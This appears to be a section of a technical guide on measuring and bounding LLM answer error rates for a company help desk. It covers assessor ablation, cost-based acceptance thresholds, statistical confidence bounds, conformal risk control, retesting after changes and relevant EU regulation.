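A company can find out which signals are worth keeping by training an assessor with all of them, then training it again without each one. The test should measure wrong answers accepted at a fixed coverage, since that is what the company wants to reduce:

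1. Collect marked answers from the job itself, and keep similar requests together when dividing them into training and test cases.
2. Choose the baseline before looking at the test cases. It should include the best uncertainty score and the kind of request, because a complicated signal may only be identifying the kind.
3. Train the assessor with every signal and find the threshold that gives the required coverage.
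4. Remove one signal, train the assessor again and adjust the threshold to restore the same coverage.
5. Count the wrong answers accepted on the test cases.
6. Put the signal back and repeat steps 4 and 5 for each of the others.
7. Remove related signals together, such as all the uncertainty scores.
8. Repeat the comparison on a kind of request, or a later month, that the training cases did not include.

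The company trains the assessor again in step 4 because the existing weights were fitted with the signal present. If it only blanked out the signal, the loss from removing it would look larger than it is.

The invented results below are for 1,000 test requests at the help desk, with 668 answers accepted each time.

| Signals removed | Wrong answers accepted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 3.0% |
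| Task length | 20 | 3.0% |
| Token probability | 21 | 3.1% |
| Agreement among samples | 22 | 3.3% |
| Demand ratings | 28 | 4.2% |
| Token probability and agreement | 34 | 5.1% |

Removing both uncertainty scores shows that they largely replace each other, so the help desk needs only one of them. Removing them one at a time could wrongly suggest that neither is useful. Token probability would take less computation than agreement, which requires several samples for every request. The help desk can also drop task length, unless it proves useful in step 8.

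The result for demand ratings needs more data, even though it looks clear. Suppose the full assessor rejects 14 wrong answers that the assessor without demand ratings accepts, and accepts 6 that the other rejects, which gives the difference of 8. If the two assessors were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 12% of the time. With 5,000 test requests and the same proportions, the split would be 70 to 30, which would very rarely happen by chance.

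## Deciding what to accept, bounding the failure rate and retesting

Once an assessor has estimated the chance that an answer is wrong, the company must decide whether to give the answer to the user, send it to a person or refuse the request. It also needs evidence that its decision rule keeps errors below the required rate, and that evidence can go out of date.

### Choosing the cheapest action

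An acceptance rule can compare the expected cost of each action. Let *p* be the chance of error, *E* the cost of a wrong answer that reaches the user, *R* the cost of a review, *m* the share of wrong answers that the reviewer misses and *F* the cost of refusing:

- Answer: *pE*
- Review: *R* + *pmE*
- Refuse: *F*

Answering directly is cheaper than a review when *p*, the probability that the answer is wrong, is below *R* / ((1 − *m*)*E*). Suppose a wrong answer costs the help desk $100 (*E*), a review costs $10 (*R*) and a refusal costs $30. If the engineer reviewing the answers misses 20% of the wrong ones (*m*), the threshold is 12.5%.

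The table applies these costs to the four groups of answers from the earlier example. It also covers questions about another manufacturer's machines, where 60% of answers are wrong and the engineer misses 70% of the errors.

| Group of answers | Chance of error | Answer | Review | Refuse | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty, no demand flag | 3% | $3.0 | $10.6 | $30 | Answer |
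| High uncertainty, no demand flag | 16% | $15.6 | $13.1 | $30 | Review |
| Low uncertainty, demand flag | 22% | $21.7 | $14.3 | $30 | Review |
| High uncertainty, demand flag | 63% | $62.5 | $22.5 | $30 | Review |
| Another manufacturer's machine | 60% | $60.0 | $52.0 | $30 | Refuse |

Refusing makes sense for the other manufacturer's machines because a review would miss most of the errors there. The thresholds also depend on how serious an error would be. If a wrong answer could damage a machine and cost $1,000, the help desk should answer directly only when the chance of error is below 1.25%, so even the safest group would need a review.

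A classical rule is to accept an answer only if its chance of error is no higher than a fixed limit. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) traces this rule to work by Chow in 1970. The rule requires calibrated estimates of *p* and a price for each kind of error. A company that can't price its errors can instead set an error tolerance, the largest share of accepted answers that may be wrong.

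### How much work an error tolerance leaves for the model

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that scores a model together with its assessor, because a model that always fails would be perfectly predictable but useless. The assessor has to predict whether the model will succeed without seeing its answer. The benchmark raises the acceptance threshold until the error rate among accepted requests falls to a given error tolerance, and the score is the share of requests still accepted.

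The researchers paired each of 41 models with each of 12 simple assessors that use only the text of the request, for a total of 492 pairs. They trained the assessors on questions from MMLU-Pro, then tested them on other MMLU-Pro questions and on BIG-Bench Hard, a different set of difficult tasks.

Most assessors separated successes from failures little better than chance, and only a few reached an AUROC near 0.7. At an error tolerance of 20%, the best pairs still accepted a good share of the MMLU-Pro questions. Coverage dropped steeply at 10% and 5% and was close to zero at stricter tolerances. The ranking of the pairs also changed with the tolerance, so a company should compare systems at the error rate it needs. On BIG-Bench Hard, coverage was lower and different pairs did best.

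The most accurate model answered 75% of the questions correctly, so one might blame the models for the low coverage. But a formula from Kotte suggests that the assessors were the main problem. If a share μ of all answers is wrong and the tolerance is α, even an assessor that rejects only wrong answers has to reject at least this share of requests:

minimum rejected = (μ − α) / (1 − α)

With 25% of answers wrong, a perfect assessor could accept 94% of requests at an error tolerance of 20%, 83% at 10% and 79% at 5%, so coverage would fall only gradually as the tolerance tightened.

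The models in PredictaBoard go up to GPT-4o and are now old, and the assessors did not use demand ratings or internal activations. But Pacchiardi and colleagues looked at the five GPT-4o failures to which its best assessor had given the highest chance of success. These were short questions, and many looked easy, which fits the earlier evidence on confident errors.

The formula also shows early on whether a target is realistic. At the help desk, 10% of all answers are wrong, so meeting a 3% tolerance requires rejecting at least 7% of requests. The combined rule in the earlier example rejected 33%, so a better signal could recover much of the lost coverage. For some targets, even the best signal would leave few requests answered. On one set of open factual questions, the small and medium-sized models that Kotte tested were wrong 80% of the time on average, so a 10% tolerance would mean rejecting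 at least 78% of requests.

### Proving a failure rate

A low failure rate in a test may be partly luck, so the company needs an upper limit on the true rate. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 299 independent tests would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. A run of 299 tests without a failure therefore supports a rate below 1% at 95% confidence.

When there are some failures, the standard exact method (called Clopper–Pearson) finds the rate *u* at which *k* or fewer failures in *n* tests would occur only 5% of the time:

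Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(*n*, *i*) *u*ⁱ(1 − *u*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* tests out of *n*. For 300 tests, the limits are:

| Failures in 300 tests | Observed rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

The company in Zhao's customer-support example, with its 2.5% limit, could therefore allow two serious failures in 300 test conversations but not three.

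To bound the error rate among accepted answers, the company can count only the tests that the rule accepts. At 67% coverage, it needs about 450 requests to obtain 300 accepted answers. If the company insists on zero failures, it will often reject a system that meets its 1% requirement. For example, a system with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing all 299 tests. With a larger test that allows a few failures, the company would make this mistake less often.

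### Why the cases that set a threshold cannot also prove it

Suppose the help desk tries 20 thresholds on the same marked answers and keeps the one with the highest coverage among those that pass. A threshold whose true error rate is too high has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If all 20 were unsafe and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 64%. Real thresholds share many of the same cases, which lowers this figure, but it can still be well above 5%.

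The simplest solution is to choose the threshold on one set of cases and test it once on another. A company with too few cases to split can instead correct for the number of thresholds it tries. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) fixes a list of thresholds in advance and divides the allowed 5% risk among them. With 100 thresholds, each gets 0.05%, and the number of failure-free tests needed to support a rate below 1% rises from 299 to 757. If no threshold passes, the method reports that the target is unattainable. A company should follow the paper's theorem rather than its pseudocode, which omits the correction and tries every observed score as a threshold.

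Kotte avoids the correction by testing thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the strictest and stopping at the first that fails. An unsafe threshold can be chosen only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, so the total risk of choosing one stays at the level of a single test. But very strict thresholds accept few cases, so the sequence may stop early for lack of evidence.

Whether a system passes can depend on the choice between separate cases and a correction. In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied a system that accepts an answer to a mathematical problem only with support from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. They wanted to show that at most 15% of accepted answers were wrong. They had 125 candidate rules and 151 cases for the final test, and repeated the experiment on 20 random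 splits of the data.

Of the 20 splits, 12 passed when separate cases were used to choose the rule, but none passed with the correction. This was because the correction required at least 49 accepted cases without an error, and Lean could prove an answer for only 28% of problems, or about 42 of the 151. Without the correction, 19 would have been enough. When the researchers used a better model to translate the problems into Lean's language, coverage rose and 17 of the 20 splits passed even with the correction.

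### Related cases and faulty judges

The bound of 1% from 299 tests assumes that the tests are independent. Zhao warns that 2,000 responses can contain much less information than 2,000 independent trials, for instance when they share users or retrieved documents. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective number of tests:

effective tests = *n* / (1 + (*g* − 1)ρ)

Here *g* is the number of tests in each group of related cases, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Suppose the help desk's 300 tests consist of ten questions about each of 30 faults, and the correlation is 0.5. The tests are then equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and a run without failures supports a failure rate below 5.3% instead of 1%. Adding more questions about the same 30 faults would barely lower this bound, so the help desk should collect questions about other faults.

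A judge that misses failures also makes the bound too low. If it catches 80% of them and reports none in 299 tests, the result supports a true failure rate below 1.25%. An LLM judge's error rate can be larger than the failure rate the company wants to measure. In one set of tests in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), the judge was wrong on 4.72% of the elements it assessed. The figure rose to 18.3% when every verdict that the software could not read counted as an error. A company therefore has to decide before the test how to count unreadable verdicts.

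### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a way to choose a threshold that keeps an average loss below a limit, whatever the model and however badly calibrated its scores. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves the original guarantee. At the help desk, the loss could be 1 when the system gives a technician a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, so a rejected request counts as 0. With *n* marked requests, an average loss *L*(λ) at threshold λ, a largest possible loss *B* and a limit α, the company accepts as many answers as it can while:

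(*n* / (*n* + 1)) × *L*(λ) + *B* / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

The second term treats the next request as if it had the worst possible loss. With 1,000 marked requests and a limit of 2%, the system can accept at most 19 wrong answers, since (19 + 1) / 1,001 is just under 2%. The combined rule from the earlier example accepted 20, so the help desk would have to make it slightly stricter.

The guarantee has two main assumptions. The loss must never rise when the rule becomes stricter, and the marked cases and the next request must be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. In practice, the new request must come from the same mix as the marked cases, with the same model and set-up.

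This 2% is a share of all requests, including those the system rejects. At two-thirds coverage, it allows about 3% of accepted answers to be wrong. The original theorem doesn't cover the error rate among accepted answers, because that rate can rise when the rule gets stricter. If the help desk raised its threshold and lost 100 right answers but no wrong ones, the error rate would rise from 20 in 668 (3.0%) to 20 in 568 (3.5%). *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to losses that can rise in this way. It relies on stability, which roughly means that one extra case hardly changes the chosen threshold. Dong and Shinnou's method bounds the error rate among accepted answers directly.

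The original guarantee is also an average over all the sets of marked cases that the company might have drawn. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) points out that the error rate with one particular set can exceed the limit without contradicting the theorem. A company usually sets its threshold once and uses it for months, so a more useful guarantee is that the chosen threshold is safe with, say, 95% probability. Kotte's method and Dong and Shinnou's both offer this kind of guarantee. Kotte uses the name conformal risk control for it too, so a company should check which guarantee a product with that label provides.

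### Limits for each kind of request

An overall limit on the failure rate can still allow a high failure rate in a small group of requests. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) points out that a group's risk can be as high as the overall limit divided by the group's share of requests. If calculations are 10% of the help desk's questions, an overall limit of 2% allows wrong answers to up to 20% of them.

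Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested the effect of changing the mix of groups after the company has set its threshold. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. They then set a threshold for each group, such as hard questions on one subject, and tried a broader group's threshold when an answer failed the narrower group's threshold.

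On a set of school science questions, this method stayed within the limit in all 500 trials for two of the three models, but coverage was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On the harder MMLU-Pro, one of those two models had to reject every question, and the other still went slightly over the limit. Separate thresholds therefore work best when the model is already fairly accurate. Each group also needs at least 29 accepted answers without an error to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 10%, and more if the company wants the guarantee to hold for all groups at once.

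### When the evidence expires

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* shows that when the mix of requests changes, the average loss rises by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. This distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in each request type's share. In the help desk's shifted mix, calculations replaced look-ups in 30% of questions. The distance is (0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3, so the 2% limit becomes 32%, which still holds but is too weak to be useful. Setting the threshold again on marked cases from the new mix restores the 2% limit.

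Larger changes can make the threshold fail entirely. Kotte moved thresholds from one dataset to another in 16 cases where the model's overall error rate on the new data was above the target, and the system missed its target in 14 of them. A method that adjusts the threshold as results come in did no better on these transfers, although it helped when the data changed gradually.

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) review how established engineering methods apply to AI and argue that evidence covers only the exact configuration that the company tested. In their example, which resembles the help desk, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single component appears to have failed, but the action is wrong. A test of the model alone would miss this problem, and so would a test run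 before the procedure changed.

Different changes affect different parts of the evidence:

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Success rates, signals and thresholds | Retest everything and retrain the assessor if necessary |
| New prompt or reasoning setting | Success rates and the meaning of some signals | Retest everything, starting with the fixed test cases |
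| New tool or document | Answers that depend on it | Retest those kinds of request |
| New user group | The wording and mix of requests, and how many errors users notice | Mark a sample of the group's requests |
| New mix of requests | The overall failure rate | Reweight the rates, then check each kind of request |
| New judge or marking rules | The measured failure rate, even if the system is the same | Mark some old cases again and compare |

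A company that rents a model may not control when the model changes. Zhao cites research by Chen and colleagues, who found that versions of ChatGPT only months apart behaved substantially differently.

### Auditing accepted answers

Reviewing rejected answers provides some labelled cases as part of normal work, but it cannot reveal the errors that matter most, which are the wrong answers the rule accepts. In the help desk's example, the combined rule accepts 20 wrong answers in every 1,000 requests and rejects 80. Engineers who see only the rejected answers will find most of the 80 but none of the 20. If a model update doubled the number of confident errors, their records might look the same. The help desk therefore also needs to mark a random sample of accepted answers.

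A larger sample makes it easier to detect a rise in the error rate. Suppose the help desk accepts about 6,700 answers a month, of which 3% are wrong, and an engineer marks 300 of them. The engineer should find about nine errors. If the help desk investigates whenever there are 15 or more, it will raise a false alarm in about 4% of normal months. If the error rate doubles to 6%, it will have about an 80% chance of noticing in the first month. A sample of 50 would be much less useful, because the expected number of errors would rise only from 1.5 to 3.

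A monthly routine could look like this:

1. Record the model version, prompt, settings, tools, documents, threshold and judge for every request.
2. Draw a random sample of accepted answers and have an engineer mark them without seeing the scores.
3. Mark a smaller random sample of rejected answers, to see how many good answers the rule turns away.
4. Compare the mix of requests and the coverage for each kind with earlier months.
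5. Rerun a fixed set of test cases, and do so after every known change as well.
6. If a check fails, send more requests to people until fresh cases support a new threshold.
7. Record the cause of each failure and the repair, then compare failure rates before and after.

The fixed cases in step 5 are good for noticing a change, but they become a poor basis for estimating a failure rate once the company has adjusted its system to pass them. The samples in step 2 should also include additional requests that are rare but serious, with the results reweighted according to the operational profile.

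Checking every month also creates more chances for a false alarm. At 4% a month, the chance of at least one in a year is 39%. The opposite problem occurs when a company keeps testing until its system passes. Some methods allow for repeated looks, including one that Kotte uses, which treats the test as a series of bets. The company starts with an imaginary stake of $1 and bets on each case that the error rate is below its limit α. With *r* equal to 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, each case changes the stake like this:

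new stake = old stake × (1 + κ(α − *r*))

The company must set the size of the bet, κ, before it sees the case, and κ can be at most 0.5. If the true error rate is α or higher, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so the company can stop and accept the system as soon as the stake reaches that amount. With a limit of 3% and κ at 0.5, each right answer raises the stake by 1.5% and each error cuts it by almost half. If the system makes no errors, the company needs 202 cases to accept it, compared with 99 in a test with a fixed number of cases, because this test lets the company stop at any time.

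Kotte also tested a monitor that accounts for repeated checks and receives the true outcome of each request. It correctly certified none of the 16 dataset transfers, while accepting 65% to 97% of requests on data where the target was achievable. This result depends on comparing the scores with true outcomes, which is another reason for regular marking.

### Counting failures against use

A count of failures means little unless the company also records how much work the system did. Pan and colleagues show this with public records from self-driving cars tested in California between December 2017 and November 2019. The failures are disengagements, in which a car leaves its autonomous mode.

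| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated change per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile. Its rate seemed to fall slightly over time, but the monthly counts varied more than they would if disengagements were independent. Once Pan and colleagues allowed for this, they could not distinguish Waymo's decline from zero. The declines at Cruise and Pony AI remained clear. Similarly, a help desk whose failures come in clusters, perhaps after a new manual, could mistake a few months with few failures for progress.

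These records are useful because the companies had to report both events and mileage. Pan and colleagues write that no comparable collection of field data for AI agents yet links failures to the amount of use and the exact system version. Most evidence on LLM reliability therefore still comes from benchmarks and simulated tasks, and a company's own audits may be the best evidence it can get about its deployment.

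### Legal duties and voluntary standards

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on accuracy only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used. The article sets no maximum failure rate, so the provider has to work out what is appropriate for the system's purpose.

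These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act to delay them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law covers. The help desk's question-answering system is not in any of the fields Cuatrecasas lists, but a similar system for screening job applicants could be.

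Technical standards are voluntary, but some can make it easier to comply with the law. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard officially published by the EU is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

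ISO/IEC 25059, an international standard first published in 2023, is a quality model for AI systems. It gives companies and their customers a shared vocabulary for properties such as robustness and a person's ability to intervene, but it does not specify how many failures are acceptable.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. In 2026, it added a draft evaluation guide called TEVV-Athlon. As Pan and colleagues describe it, an organisation states its objectives, designs an evaluation for the intended setting, takes the measurements and then questions the evidence. They add that a claim of reliability requires measured results for the system in use, and that following a framework does not itself support such a claim.

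Even where no law requires it, the help desk could publish a short statement of what it has tested, such as "In October, engineers marked 300 randomly chosen answers and found two wrong. We are therefore 95% confident that the error rate is below 2.1% for questions in English about our current machines. The system does not answer questions that need a calculation." Users would then know the measured error rate and which questions it applies to, and a customer could write the same figures into a contract to make them binding.
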